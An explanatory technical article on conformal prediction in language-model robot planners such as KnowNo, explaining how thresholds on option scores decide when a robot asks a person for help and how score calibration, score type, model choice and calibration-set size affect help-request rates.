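# Help-request rates and the quality of confidence scores in conformal robot planners

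## How does a conformal robot planner decide when to ask a person?

A conformal robot planner uses a language model to propose and score several next actions, then applies a statistical rule to determine whether the robot acts at once or asks a person. The rule comes from conformal prediction, a method that turns any predictive model's output into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Language models are useful planners because they have broad everyday knowledge, but they also produce wrong answers confidently, and people often give robots incomplete instructions.

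Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced the first planner of this kind, KnowNo (from "know when you don't know"). In their leading example, a person asks a kitchen robot to microwave "the bowl", and the counter has two bowls on it, one plastic and one metal. The instruction fits either, but the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. In the conference version of the paper, the language model gives a score of 0.44 to microwaving the plastic bowl and 0.41 to microwaving the metal one. Two less sensible options, which send the bowls to the recycling and landfill bins, get 0.08 and 0.03. Because two options score above the threshold of 0.21, the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?", and the person chooses plastic. A planner that always took the top-scoring option would also have picked the plastic bowl, but by a margin of only 0.03.

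In one example from the same paper, the robot does not need to ask. An apple and a dirty sponge are on the counter, and the person says that "it" is rotten and asks the robot to dispose of it. Putting the apple in the compost scores 0.56, and the next-highest option, putting the sponge in the landfill bin, scores 0.20. Only the apple option scores above the threshold of 0.21, so the robot can act.

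Researchers still build on this rule. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a method for training planners, constructs its sets of options the same way, and *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the same formula to a vision-language model that checks a robot's candidate actions. A survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), includes KnowNo among the planning methods with formal guarantees.

### From an instruction to five scores

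KnowNo gives a language model a text prompt containing a list of the objects the robot has detected, the person's instruction, and a few worked examples from other scenes. The model writes four candidate actions that differ in meaning. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", to cover any action the model left out. It then shuffles the options, because a model may favour certain letter labels regardless of which options they mark.

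A second prompt lists the five options, labelled A to E, and asks the model for the letter of the correct one. KnowNo scores each option by the probability that the model assigns to its letter as the next piece of text, scaled so that the five scores sum to 1.

Scoring single letters avoids the length bias that comes from scoring sentences directly. A language model assigns a probability to a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its successive pieces, so a long description of an action tends to score lower than a short one, regardless of which is correct. Single letters are all the same length. Asking for options that differ in meaning also helps, because a model choosing between two descriptions of the same action would split its probability between them. Ren and colleagues give the example of a sponge that goes into a closed drawer. One sentence may mention opening the drawer at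 the start and another at the end, but both describe the same action.

The planner puts every option whose score reaches the threshold into a prediction set. If the set holds exactly one option, a lower-level controller carries it out. Otherwise the robot asks a person, who sees the options in the set, usually rephrased as an ordinary question, and picks the right one. If the right choice is "an option not listed here", the person tells the robot what to do instead. If nothing in the set is right, the person halts the robot.

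The set can also be empty. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) discusses this possibility for rules that keep every label above a threshold. If five scores sum to 1, at least one is 0.2 or more, so the set can be empty only if the threshold is above 0.2. KnowNo asks a person when the set is empty.

### Choosing the threshold

Conformal prediction derives the threshold from examples, because a designer who set it by feel would not know how often the robot would go wrong. To build this set of examples, called the calibration set, the designer collects N scenarios of the kind the robot will meet, runs each through the option-writing and scoring steps, and has a person mark the right option. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios per experiment, and labelling them took about an hour and a half when each scenario involved a single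 decision.

Each labelled scenario then yields one number, its nonconformity score:

κ = 1 − f(x)_y

Here x is the scenario with its five options, y is the right option, and f(x)_y is the score the model gave to that option. A high nonconformity score means the model gave the right option a low score. The scores of the wrong options are not used until later, when they determine how many wrong options pass the threshold.

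The user chooses a tolerated failure rate ε, which makes the target success rate 1 − ε. The planner takes q̂ to be the empirical quantile of the nonconformity scores at level ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉/N, where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. In plainer terms, it sorts the N nonconformity scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉. The threshold is 1 − q̂, and the prediction set for a new scenario is

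C(x) = { y : f(x)_y ≥ 1 − q̂ }

A small case can be worked by hand. Take 19 labelled scenarios and ε = 0.2, so that the user wants 80% success. Then (19 + 1) × 0.8 = 16, and q̂ is the sixteenth-smallest nonconformity score. Three of the 19 are larger. Since a large nonconformity score goes with a low score for the right option, the threshold equals the fourth-lowest score that the model gave to a right option. With invented numbers, the six scenarios in which the model did worst might look like this:

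| Score of the right option | Nonconformity score | Position when sorted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 14 |
| 0.28 | 0.72 | 15 |
| 0.21 | 0.79 | 16 |
| 0.17 | 0.83 | 17 |
| 0.11 | 0.89 | 18 |
| 0.06 | 0.94 | 19 |

So q̂ is 0.79 and the threshold is 0.21, as in the microwave example.

A robot has to ask more questions when its user tolerates fewer errors. Princeton Engineering (2024), in an account for general readers, gives the example of a surgical robot, for which a user would tolerate far fewer errors than for a robot that tidies a living room. If the user in the example with 19 scenarios asks for 90% instead of 80%, the position moves from 16 to 18 and the threshold falls to 0.11. The robot still asks the same question about the two bowls. For the rotten apple, it didn't need to ask before, but now three options remain, with scores of 0.56, 0.20 and 0.12, so it has to ask.

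With 19 scenarios, a target of 96% would call for position 20, which does not exist. The method then sets no threshold, so every option enters every set and the robot asks every time.

### What the guarantee promises

Coverage is the share of scenarios in which the prediction set contains the right option. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, reproduce the standard proof that coverage reaches the target, which the 19 scenarios can illustrate. Suppose a twentieth scenario comes from the same source. The nonconformity score of its right option is equally likely to fall into any of the 20 places around the 19 sorted scores: below the smallest, between two neighbours, or above the largest. Sixteen of those places lie below the sixteenth score, and in each of them the right option reaches the threshold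 and enters the set. The chance of coverage is therefore 16 in 20, or 80%.

The probability that the set contains the right option is at least 1 − ε. If no two nonconformity scores tie, it is also at most 1 − ε + 1/(N+1), so it exceeds the target only slightly. The proof depends on the scores only through their order, so the guarantee holds even if the language model is inaccurate or its confidence scores don't match how often it is right.

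The 80% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, but a designer uses only one. By Angelopoulos and Bates's formula, coverage varies between sets of 19 scenarios with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, which falls to about 2 points for sets of 400. Ren and colleagues allow for the remaining variation by calibrating slightly more strictly than ε requires. Their guarantee then holds for the calibration set they actually use, with 99% probability over the draw of that set.

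With a person's help, the coverage guarantee for sets of options becomes a guarantee about finished tasks. When the set contains only the right option, the robot carries it out. When the set contains the right option among others, the robot asks and the person picks it. The robot can fail only when the right option is missing from the set. It then either acts on a single wrong option or asks for help, and the person stops it because no option is suitable. The right option is missing in at most a fraction ε of scenarios, so the robot succeeds in at least 1 − ε of them.

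This reasoning rests on a few assumptions:

- New scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A threshold chosen in one kitchen carries no guarantee in a different one with other objects and other habits of speech.
- The person answers correctly. Ren and colleagues do not model human error.
- The text given to the language model describes the scene accurately, and the robot can execute the chosen action. In the kitchen experiments the robot managed this for about 86% of actions, and overall success fell below the planner's own success rate as a result.

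The simple version also assumes that each scenario has one right option. When several options are acceptable, as when a person asks for a soda and would take either of two brands, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable option with the highest score. For multi-step tasks, they choose the threshold from whole sequences of decisions rather than single decisions.

### Help rate, set size and success rate

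Three measurements recur in research on these planners.

- The help rate is the share of decisions in which the robot asks a person. Some papers count whole tasks instead, so that one question anywhere in a task counts as help.
- The set size is the number of options in the prediction set, usually averaged over scenarios.
- The success rate is the share of scenarios that end correctly, including those in which a person helped. Ren and colleagues report plan success, meaning that the planner settled on a right action, separately from task success, which also requires the robot to carry it out.

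Set size and help rate tend to move together, but the help rate can differ even when the average set size is the same. If the sets in two scenarios contain one and three options, the average is two and the robot asks once. If both sets contain two options, the average is still two, but the robot asks twice. The difference matters because the theory behind KnowNo concerns set size. Sadinle and colleagues proved that keeping every option above a single threshold gives the smallest average set for a given coverage, provided that the scores are the true probabilities of each option being right. No such result covers the help rate, and Ren and colleagues list minimising it directly as future work. The help rate also doesn't distinguish necessary questions, like the one about the bowls, from needless ones.

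### Calibrated scores and discrimination

The word "calibration" has several meanings in this field. The calibration set is the labelled scenarios. Conformal calibration uses that set to pick a threshold and does not change the scores, so the plastic bowl has 0.44 before and after. Scores are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that 70% of all options scored 0.7 turn out to be right. Conformal calibration gives a planner its coverage guarantee even when the scores are far from calibrated in this sense. Ren and colleagues also use "calibrated confidence" to mean that the robot asks for enough help to meet the user's target.

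Discrimination is how well the scores separate right options from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives an example of calibrated scores that don't discriminate. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

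Confidence scores can also rank answers perfectly while being far too high. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.9 to a wrong answer and 0.99 to a right one. The AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for random guessing.

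When confidence scores separate correct from incorrect answers poorly, withholding doubtful answers also removes many correct ones, even if the scores are well calibrated. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71, which they consider typical for factual questions. Lowering its error rate to 5% this way meant withholding 52% of its correct answers.

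Two imaginary planners, each choosing among five options of which exactly one is right, illustrate the distinction. The first gives every option a score of 0.2 in every scenario. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, because one in five of the options is right. But the threshold is 0.2, so all five options reach it and the robot asks every time. The second planner always gives the right option 0.3 and each wrong option 0.175. Its scores are badly calibrated, because options scored 0.3 are right every time rather than 30% of the time. But the threshold is 0.3, so only the right option reaches it and the robot never asks.

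## Why do poor scores cost extra help requests rather than task success?

A conformal planner sets its threshold using the scores of the right options in the calibration set. If the language model gives some right options low scores, the threshold drops until enough of them pass. The robot still reaches its target success rate, but more wrong options also pass, so it has to ask a person to choose more often. According to *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025), the number of options that pass depends on the model's accuracy and on the choice of score.

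Ren and colleagues saw this when they changed the language model in KnowNo's kitchen tests, where the target success rate was 85%. With Google's PaLM-2L, the planner reached 87% plan success and asked for help in 67% of scenarios. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E over A and B, plan success was again 87%, but the help rate rose to 86%. Asking for help raised plan success, since a PaLM-2L planner that always took its top-scoring option and never asked reached only 62%.

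### Two scorers on the same 19 scenarios

Suppose models A and B score the same 19 calibration scenarios, and the user wants 80% success. As in the earlier example, each model's threshold is the fourth-lowest score it gave to a right option. Say this is 0.30 for A and 0.60 for B. Both models then score a new scenario with three options.

| Scorer | Threshold | Scores in the new scenario | Options kept | Robot |
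|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.55, 0.32, 0.13 | 2 | asks |
| B | 0.60 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 | acts |
| B, after four bad scores in calibration | 0.05 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 3 | asks |

Both models give at least 80% coverage. B needs fewer help requests because most of its correct options scored high in calibration, so its threshold can be set above the scores of most wrong options.

In the last row, B gave the right option a score of only 0.05 in four of the 19 calibration scenarios because it gave a wrong option a high score. The fourth-lowest score, and therefore the threshold, is now 0.05. B's scores in the new scenario are as clear as before, but all three options reach the threshold, so the robot asks for help.

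If the designer had left the threshold at 0.60, the prediction set would have missed the right option in four of the 19 scenarios, or 21%, which is more than the 20% the user tolerates. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 includes those four right options. But the same threshold applies to every scenario, so the robot now also asks for help wherever a wrong option scores 0.05 or more.

If only the three lowest-scoring right options had dropped to 0.05, the fourth-lowest score would still have been 0.60, and B's robot would have acted as before, with no extra help requests.

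This allowance protects success only on average, so poor scores can still lower it in one kind of scenario. If all three bad scores came from scenarios with a microwave, the robot could fail at most microwave tasks and still meet its overall target. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a predictor with a guaranteed error rate of 5% that errs for 10% of men and no women. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, applied the kind of score KnowNo uses to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a coverage target of 90%. Overall coverage was on target, but in the worst-served 5% of classes it differed from the target by an average of 23 percentage points.

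### Which errors in the scores matter

Some badly calibrated scores cause no extra help requests. Suppose a model's scores are all squared before calibration. For scorer A, the threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.09 and the new scenario's scores become 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02, so two options still pass. For scorer B, the threshold becomes 0.36 and the scores become 0.72, 0.01 and 0.0025, so one option still passes.

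The same holds for any function that preserves the order of the scores, provided that the same function applies to every score in every scenario. The right option with the fourth-lowest score keeps that rank, and every option that scored above it still does. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016) make the general point in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* that the sets depend only on how the scores order the examples, not on their values. Even severe overconfidence therefore leaves the sets unchanged if it distorts the scores in the same way everywhere. Likewise, correcting the scores with one such function may calibrate them perfectly without changing the help rate.

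The function has to keep different scores different, and rounding can make them equal. With a threshold of 0.30, an option that scores 0.28 stays out of the set. But if the software rounds scores to one decimal place, the option's score and the threshold both become 0.3, and the option enters the set.

Errors that vary between scenarios change the prediction sets because they change the order of the scores. GPT-3.5's preference for certain letters is one such error. KnowNo shuffles its options, so the right one may be labelled D in one scenario and A in the next, and its score changes with the letter.

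Vovk and colleagues note that the average set size equals the coverage plus the average number of wrong options in the set. Since the target fixes the coverage, the scores can only affect the number of wrong options, which depends on how many of them outscore the right option that sets the threshold. That number reflects discrimination at one cut-off, while the AUROC summarises discrimination over all cut-offs, so two scorers with the same AUROC can produce different help rates.

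### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the most common way to calibrate a model's scores after training. The model computes a raw number for each option and converts these numbers into scores that sum to 1. Temperature scaling divides the raw numbers by a constant T, the temperature, before the conversion. A T above 1 makes the scores more even, and a T below 1 concentrates them on the highest-scoring options.

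Dividing the raw numbers by T has the same effect as raising each score to the power 1/T and then dividing by the sum of the results, so that the new scores add up to 1. Because that sum differs between scenarios, the new score is not a single increasing function of the old one. Options within a scenario keep their order, but the order of options from different scenarios can change.

For example, temperature scaling with T = 0.5 squares the scores and rescales them. Suppose the right option in the first row below, which has a score of 0.40, sets the threshold both before and after scaling.

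| Scenario | Scores before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration scenario that sets the threshold | **0.40**, 0.30, 0.30 | **0.47**, 0.26, 0.26 |
| New scenario | 0.50, 0.42, 0.08 | 0.58, 0.41, 0.01 |

Before scaling, two options in the new scenario reach 0.40 and the robot asks. Afterwards only one reaches 0.47, and it acts.

Squaring and rescaling the scores can also make a robot ask for help when it would otherwise have acted. Suppose the threshold came from a scenario in which a wrong option scored 0.55, the right one 0.40 and another wrong one 0.05. Squaring and rescaling lowers the threshold from 0.40 to 0.34. In a new scenario, scores of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20 become 0.47, 0.42 and 0.11, so two options pass the threshold instead of one, and the robot asks.

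There is no such effect with only two options, because one score then determines the other. Temperature scaling therefore applies a single increasing function to the scores and leaves every prediction set unchanged.

In experiments, the gains and losses have roughly cancelled out. Dabah and Tirer calibrated six image classifiers by temperature scaling and compared the average set sizes at 90% coverage. They tested the kind of score KnowNo uses and a cumulative score, APS (adaptive prediction sets), which ranks the options and adds up their scores from the top option down to the one being scored. The table shows results for four of the six.

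| Images and classifier | T | KnowNo's kind of score, before and after | Cumulative score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.23 | 1.95, 1.92 | 6.34, 11.1 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 1.02 | 2.73, 2.76 | 9.6, 11.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.52 | 1.62, 1.57 | 5.31, 9.14 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 1.47 | 2.13, 2.06 | 4.26, 6.51 |

Better calibration changed the average set size by at most 0.07 options for the kind of score KnowNo uses, but it made the sets larger for the cumulative score, in two cases by more than 70%.

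Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* With KnowNo's kind of score, temperature scaling raised the average set size of one CIFAR-100 classifier from 2.23 to 2.34 and lowered it for two others, from 1.88 to 1.83 and from 1.68 to 1.65. With the cumulative score on ImageNet, temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.69% to 2.24% but increased the average set size from 9.06 to 12.1 options. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) also reports a negligible effect on KnowNo's kind of score.

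These experiments used image classifiers and measured average set size rather than how often a set held more than one option, so they are only indirect evidence about robots. Still, they give a designer little reason to expect temperature scaling alone to reduce help requests.

Xi and colleagues also tested a range of temperatures. With the type of score KnowNo uses, the prediction sets were usually smallest near T = 1 and larger at low temperatures, which push scores towards 0 and 1.

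### Scores of only 0 or 1

In the extreme case, a model gives a score of 1 to the option it picks and 0 to all the others. The correct option in each calibration example then scores 1 if the model picked it and 0 otherwise.

With 19 scenarios and a target of 80%, the threshold is the fourth-lowest of these scores. If the model picked wrongly in three scenarios or fewer, the threshold is 1, so only the model's pick reaches it and the robot never asks for help. If it picked wrongly in four or more, the threshold is 0, so every option reaches it and the robot always asks.

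A robot with such scores never asks for help if the model's error rate is within ε, and always asks if it is above. With a finite calibration set, the switch happens at a whole number of errors. For 400 calibration scenarios and a target of 85%, the basic rule makes the robot never ask if the model makes 59 errors and always ask if it makes 60, so one more mistake or one wrong label is enough to move the help rate from 0% to 100%.

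The robot that always asks for help also succeeds every time, provided people answer correctly, even though the user set a target success rate of only 85%. The usual upper limit on coverage doesn't apply here because it assumes that no two scores tie.

A version of conformal prediction that Vovk and colleagues analyse would avoid this jump by breaking the ties at random. If a model picks wrongly 25% of the time and the user wants 80% success, this version would, with a very large calibration set, keep only the model's pick in 80% of scenarios and every option in the other 20%. The robot would succeed in 0.8 × 75% + 20% = 80% of scenarios and ask for help in 20% of them, rather than in all. But it would choose at random when to ask, because scores of 0 and 1 contain no information about which picks are doubtful.

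### The scores that give the smallest sets

As mentioned earlier, Sadinle and colleagues proved that a single cut-off on the true probabilities gives the smallest average set. Write p(y|x) for the probability that option y is right, given everything in scenario x. The best rule is then

C*(x) = { y : p(y|x) ≥ t }

where t is the cut-off at which coverage is exactly 1 − ε. The theorem assumes that the probabilities don't bunch up at the cut-off.

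Using a single probability cut-off across all scenarios gives the smallest average set size for a given coverage. Suppose a rule instead keeps an option with a probability of 0.2 in one scenario and leaves out an option with a probability of 0.3 in another, equally common scenario. Swapping the two raises coverage without changing the average set size, and the designer can use the extra coverage to drop options elsewhere. Such swaps stop helping only when every option kept is at least as probable as every option left out, which means the rule uses a single cut-off.

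Scores can be calibrated without being the true probabilities. The imaginary planner that gave every option 0.2 had calibrated scores, yet it always asked for help. But the scores don't have to equal the true probabilities, because any increasing function of those probabilities gives the same prediction sets.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes an upper limit on the average set size for imperfect models. The limit rises with the model's generalisation error (how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data) and falls as the calibration set grows.

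Even with true probabilities, a robot still needs to ask for help when instructions are ambiguous. Suppose every instruction fits two bowls equally well, so that each has a probability of 0.5. A robot that acts without asking is right half the time. If it asks in a share h of scenarios, it succeeds in h + (1 − h)/2 of all scenarios. To reach 80% success it must ask in 60% of scenarios, and to reach 95% it must ask in 90%.

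*Tilted Mondrian* (2026) gives a general lower limit of this kind, based on Fano's inequality from information theory. For ε below one half and K options, the average set size, counting an empty set as one option, is at least

exp( max( 0, H − h(ε) − ε ln(K − 1) ) )

Here H is the conditional entropy of the right option, a measure of how unpredictable it remains once the scenario is known, and h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε). For the two equally likely bowls, H is ln 2, or about 0.69. With five options and a target of 95%, the limit is about 1.5 options. The smallest possible average is 1.9, so the limit is loose. At a target of 80%, the limit is only 1, which any non-empty set satisfies.

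### Why the smallest sets may not mean the fewest questions

The robot asks a person one question whether the set contains two options or five, so minimising the average set size may lead it to ask more often than necessary.

In an example from Vovk and colleagues, every scenario has three options, with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the target coverage is 80%. A single cut-off keeps the first two options every time. This gives 80% coverage with the smallest possible average set size, two options, but a robot using these sets would always ask for help.

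The planner could instead keep all three options in 60% of scenarios and only the most probable one in the other 40%. Coverage is 60% + 40% × 0.5 = 80%, as before. The average set is larger, at 2.2 options, but the robot asks for help in only 60% of scenarios.

When scenarios differ, the rule that produces the fewest multi-option sets works in a similar way. It depends only on the probability of the top option. If that probability is high enough, the robot acts; otherwise, the set includes every option. Once the robot has to ask, each extra option adds coverage without requiring another question. Vovk and colleagues object that this encourages scores that ignore differences among all the options below the top one. In the kitchen, a question to the person about two bowls would also mention the landfill bin.

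Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, propose SOCOP, a compromise that minimises a weighted sum of the share of multi-option sets and the average set size. They tested it with a 95% coverage target on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. As in KnowNo, each score was the model's probability for an option's letter.

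| Rule | Average set size | Sets with more than one option |
|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off, as in KnowNo | 2.43 | 67.5% |
| SOCOP | 2.48 | 58.7% |
| Fewest multi-option sets | 2.63 | 54.4% |

Of the three rules, the single cut-off had the smallest average set but the most sets with more than one option. SOCOP cut the share of multi-option sets by nearly 9 percentage points and added only 0.05 of an option to the average. Empty sets were extremely rare, so a robot using these sets would ask for help about as often as the last column shows. All three rules used the same model and probabilities, so a designer can reduce help requests by changing the rule, without improving the model. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen tests, by contrast, one change of model shrank the average set without reducing the help rate.

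Wang and colleagues used exam questions rather than robot tasks, and they did not test a planner. The true probabilities are also unknown in practice, so a real model is not guaranteed to produce the smallest average set or the fewest help requests.

### What a finite calibration set costs

Some help requests come from the size of the calibration set rather than from the scores. Ren and colleagues calibrate more strictly than the promised success rate requires, accepting a 1% risk (δ = 0.01) that the threshold is still too high and the robot fails more often than promised.

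An exact condition in Vovk's paper determines how much stricter they must be. For a promise of 85% success, the threshold should be no higher than the score below which 15% of all right options would fall in the long run. Of 400 calibration scenarios, about 60 should have a right option below that score. The basic rule uses the 60th-lowest right-option score as the threshold, which has roughly an even chance of being too high.

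The designer therefore picks a lower position. If the threshold is the 44th-lowest score, it is too high only when 43 or fewer of the 400 scores fall below the imagined score, and 60 are expected to. By the binomial distribution, the chance of that is just under 1%. For the 45th-lowest score, the chance of the threshold being too high is just over 1%, so the designer uses the 44th. This corresponds to calibrating at 1 − 44/401, or about 89%.

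The gap between the promise and the calibration level shrinks slowly as the calibration set grows. For the same promise of 85% with a 1% risk, the binomial calculation gives these levels:

| Calibration scenarios | Level at which to calibrate |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 93% |
| 400 | about 89% |
| 4,000 | about 86% |

Vovk also gives a simpler but cruder formula, which adds √(−ln δ / 2N) to the error rate used in calibration. With 400 scenarios, this adds 7.6 percentage points, so the designer would have to calibrate at nearly 93% and the robot would ask for help more often than it needs to. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* suggests a rule of thumb of 10/ε to 100/ε calibration examples. For ε = 0.15, that is roughly 70 to 670, which includes KnowNo's 400.

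Better scores don't reduce this margin. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that, if no scores tie, the coverage from a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution. Its shape depends on the number of scenarios and the position of the threshold, not on the quality of the scores. Any model calibrated on 400 scenarios therefore needs a target about 4 points above the promised level.

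The number of extra questions depends on the scores. If every scenario has two equally likely bowls, raising the target success rate from 85% to 89% raises the lowest possible help rate from 70% to 78%. If a model always scores the right option higher than any wrong option, including those in other scenarios, the same change adds no questions.

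## Which way of obtaining scores leads to the fewest requests?

Scoring option letters led to fewer help requests than scoring whole sentences when Ren and colleagues compared them in simulation in 2023, using PaLM-2L and the same threshold rule for both. Scoring letters requires letter probabilities, which many commercial models don't make available to developers. Developers can instead count how often a model gives each answer over repeated attempts or ask it to state its confidence, but most of the evidence on these alternatives comes from question answering rather than robots.

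### Option letters and whole sentences

In the simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls of three colours around a table. Each test used one type of ambiguous instruction. Attribute instructions gave an object an unusual name, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. Spatial instructions left the position vague, as in "next to the green bowl" when the person had one side in mind. Numeric instructions left the number vague, as in "a few blocks". The target success rate was 85%.

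| Ambiguity | Help rate with option letters | With sentence probability | With perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Spatial | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| Numeric | 79% | 100% | 100% |

Sentence probability has the length bias described earlier. If a model gives every piece of text a probability of 0.8, a sentence of eight pieces scores 0.17 and one of twelve pieces scores 0.07, even if both describe sensible actions. Options in the numeric test varied in length because they named different numbers of objects. For "a handful of receptacles", for example, one option named two bowls and another named three. Sentence probability kept an average of 4.06 of the five options in this test, compared with 2.17 for option letters.

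Perplexity corrects for length. For a sentence of k pieces with probabilities p₁ to p_k, it is

exp( −(1/k) · (ln p₁ + … + ln p_k) )

Perplexity is 1 divided by the typical (geometric mean) probability of a sentence's pieces, so a lower perplexity means a more probable sentence. Both sentences in the example above have a perplexity of 1.25, so the longer one is no longer penalized for its length.

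Ren and colleagues found no significant difference in help requests between the corrected and uncorrected sentence scores. They suggest that asking the model a multiple-choice question also produces more accurate confidence scores.

Differences in wording between scenarios may be another reason. A sentence's score depends on how common its words are as well as on whether the action is right. Suppose the typical probability of a piece is 0.60 for the right option and 0.40 for a wrong one in one scenario, but 0.40 and 0.25 in another with unusual object names. A threshold low enough to keep the right option in both scenarios also keeps the wrong option in the first. Letter scores sum to 1 within each scenario, so unusual words that affect all the options equally have less influence.

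Ren and colleagues report that sentence scores did more harm where option lengths varied more. Set size clearly followed this pattern, with sentence probability adding 0.15 options in the attribute test, 0.27 in the spatial test and 1.89 in the numeric test, where lengths varied most. The help rate followed it less closely, rising by 14, 13 and 21 percentage points respectively, although it could not rise above 100% in the numeric test.

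The type of instruction affected the help rate more than the type of score did. With letter scores alone, the help rate ranged from 18% to 79% across instruction types. In another experiment, a two-armed robot received only ambiguous instructions, such as passing an object to a person whose location wasn't given. It asked for help in 92% of scenarios and reached 84% plan success. Comparing help rates across experiments with different instructions is therefore a poor way to tell which scores are better.

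### Changing the language model

Ren and colleagues' kitchen tests with different language models also included a version of PaLM-2L with instruction tuning, which is further training on following instructions.

| Model | Plan success | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2L | 87% | 2.22 | 67% |
| PaLM-2L with instruction tuning | 86% | 1.86 | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 2.50 | 86% |

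Instruction tuning made sets of three or four options much rarer, so people had fewer options to choose from but had to answer just as many questions.

GPT-3.5's bias towards certain letters can lead to more questions. Suppose an unbiased model would give the right option 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, and the bias doubles the weight of the letter D. If the right option is A and the wrong one is D, their weights are 0.6 and 0.8, which give scores of 0.43 and 0.57. If the letters are swapped, the right option scores 0.75 and the wrong one 0.25. Some right options in the calibration set therefore get low scores only because of their letter, which lowers the threshold for every scenario. A designer could reduce the bias by averaging scores over several orderings of the options, but this would require more calls to the model.

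The test doesn't show how much of the 19-point difference in help rate came from letter bias, since GPT-3.5 may also have been worse at the tasks themselves. Only the original PaLM-2L planner ran on the physical robot.

### Adding up scores until they reach the target

Ren and colleagues also compared KnowNo's threshold with a simpler rule called Simple Set. It adds options to the set from the highest score down until their scores sum to more than 1 − ε.

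For the rotten apple, the three highest scores were 0.56, 0.20 and 0.12. With a target of 85%, Simple Set includes all three options because the first two add up to only 0.76, so the robot asks for help. Under this rule, it acts alone only if the top option scores more than 0.85. With KnowNo, it could act alone because only the top option scored above the threshold of 0.21.

Simple Set treats the scores as true probabilities and has no calibration step to correct them. If a model is overconfident, the top score passes 0.85 too often, so the robot asks too rarely and misses its target. If the model is underconfident, the robot asks more than it needs to.

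To compare the rules fairly, Ren and colleagues matched Simple Set's plan success to KnowNo's in simulation by setting Simple Set's nominal target to 76% rather than 85%. On the kitchen robot, both methods reached 87% plan success, but Simple Set asked for help in 81% of scenarios and KnowNo in 67%. Both used PaLM-2L's letter scores, so the difference came from the rule rather than the model. In the simulated tests, KnowNo's advantage grew as the instructions became more ambiguous and reached 24% at some success levels.

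Ren and colleagues published a random selection of kitchen scenarios in which KnowNo acted correctly and Simple Set asked for help. Some of the questions KnowNo avoided were pointless. When a person asked for a fruit and would have taken either the apple or the orange, KnowNo chose the apple, while Simple Set also kept "an option not listed here". A question would have been reasonable in another scenario, where a person asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer and there were two sodas and two drawers. KnowNo kept only the option of putting the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute KnowNo's choice to the model's bias towards the top drawer.

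### Counting answers from 20 prompts

Ensemble Set, another method in the same experiments, scored options by repeated prompting instead of token probabilities. The model answered the multiple-choice question 20 times, each time with a different random selection of worked examples in the prompt. An option's score was the share of those 20 times that the model chose it. Ensemble Set then added up these scores in the same way as Simple Set.

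At lower success targets, Ensemble Set achieved high success with little help. But in some scenarios the model never chose the right option in 20 attempts, so that option scored zero. As a result, Ensemble Set stopped improving beyond a certain level of help. It also took 20 times as long to run as the other methods.

Zero scores are likely with so few attempts. If the model has a 10% chance of choosing the right option on each independent attempt, there is a 12% chance that it never does so in 20 attempts. If it has a 5% chance on each attempt, the chance of never choosing the right option in 20 attempts rises to 36%, and it would take 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of choosing it at least once.

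A conformal threshold would restore the promised success rate. But if the right option scored zero in too many calibration scenarios, the robot would always ask for help, as with scores of only 0 and 1. Ren and colleagues left combining ensemble scores with conformal prediction to future work.

### Models that do not reveal token probabilities

Companies that sell access to a model over the internet often return only its text. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, reviewed 106 studies that applied conformal prediction to language models, up to early 2026. Only 19% of the models tested were closed, meaning their makers had not published the weights, and none came from Anthropic. These studies therefore provide little evidence about many of the most widely used models.

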